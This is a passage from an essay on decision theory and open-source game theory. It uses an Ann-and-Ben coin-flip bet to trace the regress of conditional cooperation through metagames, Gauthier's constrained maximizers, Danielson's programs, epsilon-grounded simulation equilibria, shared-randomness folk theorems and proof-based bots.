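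Game theorists had met this problem decades earlier. *The Visible Hand of Morality* (Danielson, 1988) quotes a 1967 article by Anatol Rapoport on Nigel Howard's theory of metagames. Howard's theory stops the regress by giving one player four rules and the other sixteen. Suppose Ben has the four rules in the table, and Ann can respond to whichever one he picks. She pays only if he picks "pay if and only if Ann would pay". With that rule he gets $450, while with any other she refuses and he gets $0 or −$50. Ben therefore picks it, and Ann does best to pay. But if both players have only the four rules, Rapoport wrote, a referee can't always determine the outcome. In his example, each player chooses to make whatever move they expect from the other.

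Howard's procedure works because one player has the last word, and nothing about Ann and Ben determines which of them it should be. Danielson agrees with Jon Elster's objection to this asymmetry and looks for rules that both players can follow on equal terms.

Yudkowsky admitted that his theory worked only when the other agents' decisions depended solely on the agent's own choice, either by stipulation, as in Newcomb's problem, or by symmetry, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. He had no general answer for many agents with different choices, each wanting its decision to depend on how the others' decisions depended on its own. In August 2009, in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, he wrote that his remaining problems were still open, except that Nesov and Dai might have solved one, presumably the coin-flip bet, with updateless decision theory. His 2010 paper, *Timeless Decision Theory*,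 claims mutual cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where symmetry is available.

One commenter suspected that a fully general solution would have to be a halting oracle, a device that can tell whether any given program will ever finish. No computer can do this. Someone replied that this is a danger when the opponents may be arbitrary programs, but that this regress has a simple starting point that "keeps passing the recursive buck". That seems right for Ann and Ben, whose rules are short and easy to understand but don't determine what happens.

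### Accepting bets only from those who know

Another commenter under *Timeless Decision Theory* asked whether self-reference was allowed, and proposed a strategy called X. The bettor accepts a bet only if the other party has analysed the bettor well enough to know that the bettor always uses X. This definition is short because it refers to X by name. Without the name, it would go on forever, because the bettor has precommitted to accepting bets from people who know that the bettor has precommitted to accepting bets from people who know, and so on.

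The commenter was thinking of Omega, and there the condition has some use, since it turns away a stranger who is only guessing at what the bettor would do. In the two-sided bet it doesn't protect Ann. Ben may know all about her commitment and still refuse to pay, which earns him $500 and costs her $50. She needs a condition about what Ben would do:

Ann accepts if and only if Ben accepts on this same condition.

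Ben adopts the same rule with the names exchanged. Suppose both predict perfectly. There are four possible outcomes to check.

| Ann | Ben | Have both followed the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Accepts | Yes |
| Accepts | Refuses | No, Ann accepts someone who refuses |
| Refuses | Accepts | No, Ben accepts someone who refuses |
| Refuses | Refuses | Yes |

An assignment of choices that satisfies everyone's rule at once is a fixed point, and this rule has two, one where everyone accepts and one where everyone refuses. When Ann and Ben both refuse, neither has made a mistake. Ann correctly predicted that Ben would refuse, and she followed her rule by refusing too, but she is still $450 worse off than if they had both accepted.

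Making the chain longer doesn't help, because both can refuse while Ann knows that Ben refuses, Ben knows that she knows it, and so on for any number of steps. They also can't reach agreement by adjusting to each other. If Ann starts by accepting and Ben by refusing, and each then copies the other's last choice, they swap places forever.

So the commenter's condition turns an infinite sentence into a finite one, but something else has to determine whether the agent accepts the bet.

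### The smallest and largest sets

One can treat Ann and Ben's rule as a definition of the set of people who accept. Each of them belongs to the set exactly when the other does, so the empty set and the set containing both people each satisfy the definition.

We find the smallest set by starting with nobody and adding people only when the rule requires it. Ann can't enter until Ben has, and Ben can't enter until Ann has, so the set stays empty. Many familiar definitions work this way. For example, your descendants are your children and the children of your descendants. If that definition didn't include your children directly, nobody would count as your descendant. Ann and Ben's set is empty because their rule doesn't include anyone directly.

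We find the largest set by starting with everyone and removing only those who break the rule. Ann may stay because Ben is in the set, and Ben may stay because Ann is, so nobody leaves and both accept.

Mathematicians call building up from nothing induction, and cutting down from everything coinduction. Lescanne (2015), in *The risk of divergence*, applies coinduction to games that can go on forever, and holds that moving from finite games to infinite ones changes both the concepts and the tools of reasoning. A chain of conditions with no last link seems to suit the method. But coinduction doesn't guarantee a good outcome, and the paper's main result is that rational agents may have strategies under which play never ends. Ann also can't use coinduction to find out which reading Ben has adopted. If she takes the largest set and he takes the smallest, she pays and he refuses.

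For Ann and Ben, the two readings differ in whether each refuses until there is a reason to accept or accepts until there is a reason to refuse. Ben can settle the matter by adding one unconditional clause that states what he will do whenever the rule leaves him undecided. If Ann believes him, both will accept if he has committed to accepting, and both will refuse if he has committed to refusing. Computer programs can settle it mechanically, by simulating each other or by proving theorems about each other.

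A commenter suggested cutting off the chain at the depth where one's uncertainty about the other agent has grown too large, and assuming that the other agent acts randomly there. Suppose that at that depth Ben pays half the time regardless. Paying him is then worth 0.5 × $450 − 0.5 × $50 = $200, and refusing is worth 0.5 × $500 = $250, so the best reply is to refuse. One level up, Ann expects a refusal whatever she does, so she refuses too, and the same happens at every level above. The commenter wondered whether an agent that couldn't solve the whole recursion would have to fall back on causal decision theory. With this stopping assumption it would. But two agents both pay if they assume payment at the bottom and copy the prediction instead of choosing the best reply, so the outcome depends on the arbitrary assumption made at the bottom.

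### What symmetry can settle

Yudkowsky stopped the regress in the Prisoner's Dilemma by expecting the other agent to reason the same way about a symmetrical problem and reach the same conclusion. Ann and Ben face the same figures, so if they also reason alike, they will either both pay or both refuse. Both paying is better, because it is worth $450 and both refusing is worth nothing.

Symmetry alone doesn't settle whether Ann should pay, because the rule has already excluded the outcomes in which only Ann or only Ben accepts, and the two that remain are both symmetrical. The comparison between $450 and $0 favours paying, but Ann can use it only if she may choose as though she were choosing for both of them. A commenter objected that if such reasoning is allowed, nobody needs Yudkowsky's theory to solve the Prisoner's Dilemma. The reply was that if one can prove that two computations have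 the same structure, and so the same output, it doesn't matter that they contain an unresolved regress. But an agent also needs a decision theory that allows it to act on such a proof. Timeless decision theory allows this, while causal decision theory doesn't, because Ann's choice has no effect on Ben's.

Someone else pointed out that identical strategies can produce different behaviour if they involve chance. This is true, but it isn't a problem in the two-sided bet. If Ann and Ben each pay with probability *p*, each can expect $500*p* − $50*p* = $450*p*. This is highest when *p* is 1, so they have no reason to randomise.

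Ann also doesn't need Ben to be her exact copy. Let *s* be her probability that his choice will mirror hers, and suppose that otherwise he decides independently. Counting the likeness as evidence, she finds that paying beats refusing by

*s* × $450 − (1 − *s*) × $50 = $500*s* − $50,

which is positive when *s* is above 10%. This is the threshold for discrimination again, with $100 divided by $1,000.

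Ten percent is a modest requirement, but people may be less willing to assume that the other player is like them when more is at stake. One commenter imagined playing ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against Yudkowsky, with 75 cents a round for each if both cooperated, and expected to finish with the full $7.50. Ten rounds give each player the chance to retaliate, so this isn't a pure test of symmetry. Another commenter said they would hesitate to assume such a likeness if they had more to lose. If they were unknowingly matched against themselves, they would then defect when cooperation was worth most.

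The symmetry disappears when the two sides have different options. Suppose Ben can also do a smaller favour, which costs him $40 and is worth $600 to Ann. If he does this one and Ann does her usual one, her expected gain is $300 − $50 = $250, and his is $500 − $20 = $480. Both arrangements beat mutual refusal, but Ann prefers the one worth $450 to each and Ben prefers the one that gives him $480. Telling them both to expect the matching conclusion doesn't settle which arrangement that is. A commenter who had closed the regress with a program that refers to its own text thought that asymmetrical cases are hard because it is hard to divide gains fairly. The commenter thought the same trick would work once everyone accepted a method of division. That seems correct in this example, since self-reference can tie Ann's payment to Ben's but doesn't determine how large the favours should be.

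### Holmes and Moriarty

The economist Oskar Morgenstern described a similar regress in a 1935 article against the assumption that people in an economic equilibrium have perfect foresight. *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium* (Glasner, 2017) quotes his example, in which Sherlock Holmes takes a train from London to Dover with Moriarty in pursuit. Holmes expects Moriarty to hire a faster train and catch him in Dover, so he gets off at a station on the way. A cleverer Moriarty would foresee this and go to the same station, but then Holmes, foreseeing that, would stay on to Dover, and Moriarty would change his plan again. Morgenstern thought that only an arbitrary decision, never knowledge, could break this chain, and that the other side would have to foresee that decision too.

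The two regresses look alike but differ in how many fixed points they have. Holmes wants to be where Moriarty isn't, while Moriarty wants to be where Holmes is, so no pair of choices satisfies both and there is no fixed point. An arbitrary resolution is therefore useless to Holmes, because Moriarty will act on it once he foresees it. Such a resolution would work for Ann and Ben, who have two fixed points. If both resolve to pay, and both foresee this, each has the reason to pay that their rule requires.

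Glasner credits Friedrich Hayek with the answer to Morgenstern. Hayek explained in 1937 that correct foresight is part of the definition of equilibrium, not a cause of it, since people's plans fit together only if their expectations about one another are right. In the two-sided bet, likewise, Ann and Ben are by definition at one of the fixed points if they predict each other perfectly, but that doesn't tell us which one or how they got there. Much of the confusion about the regress comes from expecting perfect prediction to produce an answer.

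In game theory, which Morgenstern later helped to found, the solution for Holmes and Moriarty is to choose at random. If both stations are equally good for an escape, each man should toss a coin to choose between them. Holmes then gets away half the time, and neither man can improve his chances, even if he knows that the other is tossing a coin. Glasner adds that a single encounter without random choice has no equilibrium, so correct foresight is impossible. This solution doesn't help Ann and Ben, because neither is trying to be unpredictable.

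### Gauthier's conditional cooperators

Philosophers argued over the two-fixed-point version of the problem in the 1980s, after David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) tried to show that morality is rational for self-interested people. Gauthier distinguishes straightforward maximizers, who always do what serves them best, from constrained maximizers. According to MacIntosh's summary in *Two Gauthiers?* (1989), Gauthier argues that it is rational to acquire a disposition to behave morally towards people with a similar disposition, because doing so brings the greatest benefit one can get in dealing with them.

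The circularity comes from the phrase "similar disposition". To know whether to cooperate with Ben, Ann has to know whether he is a constrained maximizer. He is one if he cooperates with constrained maximizers, so he has to know whether Ann is one, which depends on whether she cooperates with people like him. In *No Place to Hide*, Viminitz (1996) calls this Gauthier's coherence problem and discusses solutions by Richmond Campbell and Danielson.

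Gauthier also gave a more exact account, which Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, quotes. A constrained maximizer estimates how likely the others are to cooperate and works out what she can expect if she cooperates. She then does so only if this is more than she could expect if nobody did. Let *q* be Ann's probability that Ben would pay. Paying is worth $500*q* − $50 to her, and universal refusal is worth nothing, so she pays when *q* is above 10%. (A straightforward maximizer compares paying with refusing at the same *q*, finds refusing $50 better, and refuses.)

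This definition avoids the circular phrase but still has two fixed points. If both pay, each correctly sets *q* at 1, expects $450 and pays. If both refuse, each correctly sets *q* at 0, expects to lose $50 by paying and refuses. Their first estimates can determine which outcome they reach. If Ann and Ben each begin by giving a stranger a 50% chance of paying, both find that paying is worth $200, so both pay, and once they foresee this they raise their estimates to 100%. If both begin at 5%, each expects to lose $25 by paying, and their estimates fall to zero. Gauthier's agents therefore reach cooperation from a wide range of starting points, unlike agents who merely match each other. But they need some initial confidence in each other, which the definition doesn't supply.

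According to MacIntosh, Campbell replies that the disposition must be a kind of stable reflex to cooperate with others who have a similar reflex. The reflex exists before anyone predicts anything, so Ann can look for it in Ben without first asking what he will decide. But Ann then pays because of a mechanism she can't switch off, and MacIntosh argues that paying for this reason is neither voluntary nor rational, even if she was rational to acquire the mechanism. He prefers to say that constrained maximizers have come to want to cooperate with people who share this desire. Paying is then voluntary, but it is also what Ann most prefers, so nothing is constraining her. This interpretation is also still circular, because the desire is to cooperate with people who have that very desire.

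Danielson answers the charge of incoherence with a computer program. He calls the strategy Selfsame Cooperation and writes it in something close to Prolog, a language in which programs consist of statements of the form "this is true if that is true". Ann's program contains the statement that she cooperates with Ben if he is committed to Selfsame Cooperation with her, and Ben's contains the corresponding statement about her. If each program checked the other's commitment by working out what the other would do, neither would finish. Danielson avoids this by using a Prolog command that checks whether a program contains a given statement without running the program. Ann's program searches Ben's for the statement that he cooperates with her if she is committed to Selfsame Cooperation with him, finds it, and cooperates. Ben's program does the same with hers.

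The check takes one step because Ann looks at what Ben's program contains instead of predicting what Ben will do. A program that cooperates with its own kind can therefore run and give an answer, which is enough to show that such a rule can be coherent. Danielson (1992), in *Artificial Morality*, went on to build moral robots that did better than amoral competitors in a tournament of games that included the Prisoner's Dilemma. The method requires that Ann can read Ben's program and that Ben has written the condition in the form she looks for. If he has written the same policy in other words, she won't recognise it and will refuse, although he would have paid.

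Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, raises an objection closely related to Yudkowsky's admission about his own theory. He argues that Gauthier's case for becoming a constrained maximizer applies only to a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. The newcomer can treat rule-followers as fixed functions, as the bettor treats Omega, but can't treat other rational actors that way because they are choosing their dispositions too.

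Selfsame Cooperation partly answers this objection. Suppose Ann has to choose between this rule and always refusing. If Ben has also chosen Selfsame Cooperation, the rule earns her $450 instead of nothing. If he always refuses, she gets nothing either way. If he always pays, she gets $500 either way, because his program doesn't contain the statement she looks for and so she refuses. She can't lose by adopting the rule against these three opponents, so she doesn't need to predict which one Ben will be. But if Ben might adopt a conditional rule with different wording, Ann can gain from cooperation only if their wordings match, so each has to guess the other's.

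## What happens when two agents simulate each other?

Danielson's program searches the other program for a particular statement, so it refuses a partner who has written the same policy in different words. Ann could avoid this by running Ben's program to find out what it does. Suppose Ann and Ben each submit a program that decides whether its owner will pay if picked by the coin, and each program can read and run the other. Ann's program runs Ben's and copies its decision, and Ben's program does the same with hers.

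Neither program ever gives an answer. Ann's starts by running Ben's, which starts by running a copy of Ann's, which starts by running another copy of Ben's, and so on without end, however fast the computer is.

### Why a time limit doesn't help

Game theorists call this arrangement a program game, and its rules must specify what happens when a program never finishes. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Caspar Oesterheld (2022) suggests a default outcome such as refusal. Under that rule, Ann and Ben both get nothing, although each was ready to match the other.

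Ann could instead make her program stop simulating after an hour. If it then refuses, and Ben's program has the same limit, both refuse. If it pays when the hour is up, Ben can submit a program that idles for two hours and then refuses. Ann's program still pays, which is worth $500 to Ben and costs Ann $50.

The loop needs two simulators, so it doesn't arise with Omega. Oesterheld told podcast host Daniel Filan in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026) that copying would also work if the players moved in turn. If Ann publishes her copying program first, Ben can read it and submit a program that simply pays, and each earns $450. But they have to agree on who goes first, because if each waits to read the other's program, neither submits one.

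### Can a predictor and its opponent both finish?

Ann and Ben want their choices to match. An agent that instead wants to prove its predictor wrong poses a different problem, because it can do the opposite of any prediction it hears.

An agent may be able to defy a counterpart's prediction even if the counterpart keeps it secret. The philosopher Michael Scriven argued in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) that someone determined to avoid prediction could work out the secret prediction and do the opposite. An avoider with the same data and powers of calculation as the predictor can repeat the predictor's calculation. Scriven concluded that some human choices are unpredictable in principle.

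David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that he had assumed both parties would have time to finish. The predictor has to follow the avoider's calculation to its end, and the avoider has to follow the predictor's. How much calculation each needs therefore depends on how much the other does. Suppose that following a calculation takes at least one step more than the calculation itself. If the predictor takes *p* steps and the avoider takes *v*, both can finish only if

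*p* ≥ *v* + 1 and *v* ≥ *p* + 1.

Together these require *p* ≥ *p* + 2, which is impossible. Scriven's argument requires a predictor and an avoider that both have enough time, but no such pair exists. There may be a predictor with enough time for any given avoider, and an avoider with enough time for any given predictor.

The same inequalities rule out Ann and Ben's copying programs, even though neither person is trying to avoid prediction. Each program would have to contain the other's entire calculation, which is impossible whether Ann and Ben want to agree or differ.

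The physicist David Wolpert proved more generally that any given prediction algorithm must fail on at least one prediction task, a result stated in Wolpert and Benford (2010), *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* This rules out a counterpart that can predict everything, but the coin-flip bet only requires one that can predict whether this bettor would pay after losing. An algorithm can do that and still fail at some other task. The theorem also doesn't make any particular bettor unpredictable, and Wolpert and Benford say that it does not resolve Newcomb's paradox.

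They instead attribute the difficulty to the assumption that the bettor and the predictor can each set their own probabilities independently. Suppose a bettor pays with probability 3/4, deciding by a private random draw that is independent of the prediction. A predictor that always predicts payment is then right 75% of the time, and no other method does better. Its accuracy depends on the bettor, so one can't also stipulate that it is perfect. A bettor can thus make herself hard to predict without simulating anyone, though she earns the prize by being predictably willing to pay.

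### When the stronger computer loses

The agent with more computing power can do worse, even though it can finish simulating the other. An example is a problem that Drescher posed in 2010, known on LessWrong as "agent simulates predictor".

In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is weaker than the chooser. It can't simulate the chooser in detail, so it relies on a general understanding of how the chooser reasons. The chooser can run the predictor's whole calculation and find out whether the opaque box contains the $1 million. Once it knows, it treats the contents as settled and takes both boxes, because that adds $1,000 either way. The predictor can foresee this without a simulation, so it leaves the opaque box empty. The chooser correctly calculates that the box is empty, takes both boxes, and gets $1,000. A chooser too weak to work out the prediction might have taken only the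 opaque box and received the $1 million.

The same thing can happen in the two-sided bet. Suppose Ann can run Ben's program to the end, while Ben knows only what kind of reasoner she is. If she finds that he would pay, refusing gives her $500 instead of $450. If she finds that he wouldn't, refusing saves her $50. So Ann refuses either way, Ben expects this and refuses too, and both get nothing.

The extra computing power hurts Ann only because of how she uses the result. If Ben knew she would copy his answer, he would get $450 by paying and nothing by refusing, so he would pay. An updateless agent might also avoid this harm by choosing its policy before working out Ben's answer, much as it would choose before computing a digit of π. To do so, it has to recognise in advance which calculations would reveal his answer and postpone them until it has chosen its policy.

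### Paying occasionally without looking

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) modifies two programs that copy each other so that they finish. With a small probability ε, each program pays without running the other program. Otherwise, it runs the other program and copies the result.

Let ε be 0.05 for both Ann and Ben. Ann's program has a 5% chance of paying at once. If it doesn't, it runs Ben's program, which has its own 5% chance of paying at once, and so on. The chance that the chain is still going after *n* runs is 0.95ⁿ, which is about 36% after 20 runs and 0.6% after 100. This chance approaches zero as *n* grows, so the chain ends with probability 1.

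To find the average length, let *N* be the expected number of program runs, counting Ann's own. Her program runs once, and with probability 1 − ε it starts a chain of the same kind. So

*N* = 1 + (1 − ε)*N*,

which gives *N* = 1/ε, or 20 runs at ε = 0.05. The first of these is the real program and the other 19 are simulations. Ben's real program starts a separate chain of its own, so the bet takes 40 runs on average.

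A chain of simulations can end only when some program pays without simulating the other agent. Every program above it in the chain copies that payment, so Ann and Ben always pay, and each can expect $450.

The rare unconditional payment selects the outcome in which both accept, as Ben's extra clause did for the rule with two fixed points. If both programs refused whenever they didn't look, instead of paying, both would always refuse. If Ann's program pays in that case and Ben's refuses, hers pays about 51% of the time overall and his about 49%. Ann then averages about $218 and Ben about $232, roughly half of what they could have had.

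Only one of the two programs needs the clause, because Oesterheld allows one party's ε to be zero as long as the other's is not. The chain is then about twice as long. If the chain begins with Ann's program and only Ben's can stop, with probability 0.05 each time it runs, the chain takes 40 runs on average instead of 20.

### Does refusing ever profit?

Suppose Ann submits a program that always refuses to pay. With probability ε, Ben's program pays her without simulating hers; otherwise, it simulates her program and copies the refusal. Her expected payoff is therefore ε × $500, or $25 at ε = 0.05, compared with the $450 she would get by paying.

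She might do better with a program that pays only sometimes. If it pays with probability *p*, Ben's pays with probability ε + (1 − ε)*p*, and she can expect

$500(ε + (1 − ε)*p*) − $50*p* = $500ε + *p*($450 − $500ε).

This rises with *p* as long as ε is below 0.9, so always paying is then her best reply. No other program could do better, because Ben's program responds only to how often hers pays. The same reasoning applies to Ben, so neither gains by changing programs, and the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

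The limit of 0.9 on ε follows from the earlier threshold for discrimination. Ben's program pays a payer with probability 1 and a refuser with probability ε, so its discrimination is 1 − ε, which must exceed $100/$1,000. At Nesov's stakes, ε could be almost 0.99. In Oesterheld's Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and a lone defector gets 4. In this game, the equilibrium holds for ε up to 2/3.

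Ben still has to choose a value of ε. A small one wastes less money on refusers but takes longer to run.

| ε | Average runs in a chain | What a refuser gets | What Ben gets from a refuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | $5 | −$0.50 |
| 0.05 | 20 | $25 | −$2.50 |
| 0.5 | 2 | $250 | −$25 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | $450 | −$45 |

If Ben expects to meet mostly payers and computing uses a lot of resources, he may well prefer 0.5 to 0.05, because he gains little from correctly predicting refusers he rarely meets.

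The clause gives a sensible answer even when one agent is contrary. If Ann's program runs Ben's and does the opposite, the chain still ends at ε = 0.05, with Ann's program paying about 49% of the time and Ben's about 51%. No definite prediction of her choice could have been correct, but these probabilities are consistent with both programs. Being contrary reduces Ann's average payoff from $450 to $232.

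### Tit for tat without the waiting

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Paying without running the other program corresponds to the first round, when there is no earlier move to copy. Running the other program replaces waiting to see what the other player does.

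The comparison extends to other two-player games. Any strategy for a repeated game that depends only on the other player's last move can become a program for a single game, and Oesterheld proves that the program shares properties of the strategy. For example, tit for tat loses slightly to a player who always defects, because it cooperates in the first round. Ben's $2.50 loss to a refuser corresponds to that first-round loss.

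A program that usually runs one simulation can't collect enough information to carry out strategies that need a longer memory. One of these, grim trigger, defects forever once the other player has defected, so it depends on the whole history. Another repeats its own last move after the other player cooperates and switches after a defection, so it depends on both players' last moves.

Simulation works even when the two programs are written differently. Ben can rename his variables or reorder the steps, and Ann's program will still get the right answer by running his. Several economists and computer scientists have instead proposed programs that cooperate only with an exact copy of themselves. One extra space in Ben's copy would make two such programs defect, as Oesterheld pointed out to Filan. Oesterheld also shows that the simulating program reaches mutual cooperation with several programs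 that search for proofs about each other.

Simulation would fail here, as it would for Omega, if the simulated program could tell that it was being simulated. In a program game, the program receives the same kind of input whether the run is simulated or real, so it can't tell the difference unless it can consult something outside the game, such as a clock or a bank balance.

### Unconditional payers and wasted runs

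The program also pays someone who would have paid regardless. Refusing such a person would earn Ann another $50, and Filan finds it sad that she passes this up. In the tournaments he describes, some people write bad programs, which a good entrant would exploit.

Oesterheld answered that an apparently unconditional payer may be part of a test. Suppose Ben chooses at random between two programs. Giver always pays. Checker simulates Ann's program against Giver and pays only if Ann's program pays in that simulation. When Ann's program meets Giver, it may be inside Checker's simulation. Refusing to pay Giver earns her $50 more when the meeting is real, but it makes Checker withhold a payment worth $500 to her. If Ben is equally likely to have chosen either program, she should pay Giver.

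Ben can extend the list with a program that checks how Ann treats Checker, another that checks how she treats that program, and so on. How seriously Ann should take these possibilities depends on who wrote the program she is facing. Oesterheld would expect a program like these from someone who knows the research on program games, and an ordinary mistake from someone who had thought about the game for ten minutes.

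*A failed solution to open-source game theory* mentions potentially long run times as a weakness of the program, and Filan thinks the back-and-forth is wasteful because nearly all the runs only start another run. Oesterheld replied that a clever compiler could skip them. If it recognised that both programs have this form, it could draw the length of the chain at random from the right distribution and pass the final payment directly to the first run. For Ann and Ben, the answer is a payment whatever the length, so the compiler wouldn't even need the draw. But it would have to recognise the pattern, and a compiler made for Ann's wording might miss it in Ben's.

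### Why a third party breaks the method

If a third party, Cara, joins and each program simulates both of the others whenever it looks, new branches can appear faster than old ones stop. At ε = 0.05, each program starts 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 simulations on average, and each of these starts another 1.9, which makes about 613 simulations at the tenth level.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, work out the chance that the process ever ends. Call it *h*. A program finishes if it doesn't look, or if it looks and both of its simulations finish, so

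*h* = ε + (1 − ε)*h*².

This equation has two solutions, 1 and ε/(1 − ε). When ε is below one half, the chance of finishing rises towards the smaller solution as the time allowed increases, but never passes it. At ε = 0.05, the smaller solution is 1/19, or about 5%. Raising ε above one half would make the process end, but each program would then pay more than half the time without looking, which would greatly weaken the penalty for refusing.

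In some games, simulating one other player chosen at random is enough to sustain cooperation. Cooper and colleagues give a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which a cooperator gives every player 1, including herself, and a defector keeps 2 instead. Each program simulates a random opponent and copies its action. A defection spreads through everyone's simulations, and defecting isn't profitable as long as ε is at most 1/3. The players don't need to know who defected first, because withdrawing cooperation punishes everyone.

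This shortcut fails when the punishment has to fall on a particular person. In another of their examples, retold here with Ann, Ben and Cara, Ann and Ben can each either give all three players 3 or keep 8. Cara can take 3 from one of them and give it to the other. A defector gains 5, so losing the other's gift of 3 wouldn't deter him, but also having Cara take 3 from him would. Suppose Cara simulates only Ben and finds him defecting. She can't tell which of them to penalise, because Ben may have started it or may be punishing Ann after his own simulation showed her defecting.

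### Making the simulations stop together

Cooper and colleagues repair the method by making all the simulations stop at the same point. Every program receives the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many come before the first one below ε. This count is the program's position in an imaginary repeated game.

Suppose ε is 0.05 and the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02. Three numbers come before 0.02, so the count is three. Ann's program runs all three programs, including itself, on three shortened lists, which begin at 0.31, 0.88 and 0.02. A program whose list begins at 0.02 has a count of zero and acts without running any simulations. A program whose list begins at 0.88 has a count of one and runs only simulations that start at 0.02. Each simulation has a lower count than the program that runs it, so no chain can go deeper than three levels.

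Ann's program now has a record of what everybody would do in three earlier rounds. Cara's has the same record, so it can check who defected first. The longer record also allows grim trigger and other strategies that depend on more than the last move.

The process ends with probability 1 even if the parties choose different values of ε. It can still be very slow because many branches repeat the same simulation, and for small ε the expected running time is infinite. Storing and reusing each result makes the expected running time finite, because three programs and three shortened lists require only nine different simulations.

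Cooper and colleagues prove that when these programs have a shared list, any possible set of payoffs can arise in equilibrium if it gives each player more than the others could limit that player to. Game theorists call this kind of result a folk theorem. In the two-sided bet, Ann can always get $0 by refusing, so any arrangement worth more than that to both parties qualifies.

This includes some that Ann would be unlikely to choose. If she always pays and Ben pays one time in five, she can expect 0.2 × $500 − $50 = $50, while he can expect $500 − 0.2 × $50 = $490. Both do better than if they both refused, so suitable programs could hold them to this division. Oesterheld told Filan that he has very mixed feelings about folk theorems, because they allow so many bad outcomes as well as good ones. As with Ben's smaller favour, the parties still have to agree on one bargain.

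The programs also have to agree on the list of random numbers. A program that used private random numbers could hide a defection from the others' simulations, so the programs punish any use of them. That may be harsh on someone with a legitimate reason to randomise, such as choosing a password.

Others have used shared randomness for related purposes. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure*, adapt the program to players who have private information and may need to reveal it before they can cooperate. According to Cooper and colleagues, DiGiovanni and Clifton's programs also rely on a shared device that makes all simulations stop at the same depth. Cooper and colleagues also describe a 2024 proposal by Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer that gives players a single device that simulates their interaction. With probability 1 − ε, the simulated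 players have such a device too. This proposal also supports a full folk theorem, but everyone has to use the central device, whereas Ann, Ben and Cara can each run their own simulations.

### When each party has its own random numbers

Without a shared list of random numbers, each program has to pass its own to its simulations, so Ann's simulated history differs from Ben's. Hers may show Cara defecting while his shows everyone cooperating, and the two may then respond to different events, neither of which happened.

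This does not matter for the coin-flip bet. Ann's payoff is the sum of two parts, $500 if Ben pays and −$50 if she pays. Cooper and colleagues prove that when every player's payoff splits up in this way, private random numbers can sustain any outcome that the players could reach by choosing independently, provided that each player gets more than the payoff the others could hold them to. Mutual payment meets this condition. The result would also cover a version with three or more parties in which each payment brought fixed gains to the others, whoever else paid. Cara's game also has payoffs of this kind, and cooperation is an equilibrium there when ε is below 1/6.

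The guarantee can fail when a punishment works only if two players carry it out together. Cooper and colleagues imagine three pirates with 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who runs off with a larger share gets 14, unless both of the others hire lawyers, in which case everyone gets 9.

Suppose a pirate defects three quarters of the time, using a random number that the other two can't share. Each of them independently detects this in simulation at most three quarters of the time, so both hire lawyers at most 9/16 of the time, and the defector averages 10.75 gold pieces. If they instead punish the defector by running off with the gold themselves, the defector still averages about 10.66. Both averages are higher than the 10 pieces from cooperation.

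The pirates' problem extends beyond the ε programs. Cooper and colleagues consider a broad class of programs that use other programs only by running them, and require that they still finish when one player switches to a different program that finishes. Even these programs can't sustain full cooperation among the pirates without shared random numbers.

Some of them do achieve more than the ε programs, though. Imagine that Ann has $3 and may send it to Ben, which doubles it to $6. A fair Ben returns $4 and keeps $2, while a greedy one keeps all $6. The situation resembles Parfit's hitchhiker, since Ann should trust Ben only if she can predict that he will be fair. Suppose Ann simulates him once and sends the money if the simulated Ben is fair. If Ben is greedy with probability *q*, he can expect

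(1 − *q*)($2 + $4*q*).

This reaches $2.25 when *q* is 1/4, so occasional greed pays better than the $2 he gets by always being fair. Now suppose she simulates him twice, with independent random numbers, and sends the money only if he is fair both times. He can then expect

(1 − *q*)²($2 + $4*q*),

which is $1.69 at *q* = 1/4 and never exceeds $2. Simulating him a second time removes his reason to be greedy.

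Ann can do this safely because Ben's program doesn't simulate hers. If it did, each run could start two more, and the tree of simulations would grow again unless each new simulation began closer to a stopping point. Cooper and colleagues leave open exactly which outcomes simulation can sustain when the parties share no random numbers.

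## Can proof close the regress?

Programs that simulate each other finish only if at least one of them sometimes pays without simulating the other. A program can avoid simulation by reading the other program's text and working out what it would do. The simplest check is whether that text matches its own.

### Programs that recognise their copies

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz gave program games their standard form in 2004. The players' programs form a program equilibrium if no player could do better by submitting a different one.

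*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea to the 1980s, when the game theorist Ken Binmore suggested that players modelled as computing machines could exchange their code before play, although he thought cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma irrational. J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, which Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot. The program needs its own text to compare with its opponent's, and it can build that text from a template stored inside it, a trick that programmers call quining.

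If Ann and Ben both submit CliqueBot, no regress arises, because comparing two texts character by character takes a limited number of steps and involves no prediction. When the texts match, Ben's program must get the same result as Ann's, so both pay and each can expect $450. If Ben submits anything else, Ann's program refuses and he gets at most $0, so he has no reason to switch. Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for programs of this kind, and Cooper and colleagues report that it doesn't need shared random numbers.

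Any trivial difference, such as the extra space in Ben's copy, breaks these equilibria. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that two such programs also defect if they are written in different programming languages. Ann could give her program a list of other texts to accept, but then she would have to do all the reasoning about them beforehand, and her program would still refuse a willing partner whose program wasn't on the list. Danielson's program, which looks for one particular statement in the other's code, has a milder form of the same weakness.

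### Paying on proof

Ann cares about what Ben's program does, not how he wrote it, so she can submit a program that looks for a mathematical proof that Ben's program would pay. Her program pays if it finds one and otherwise refuses. Barasz and colleagues call this program FairBot.

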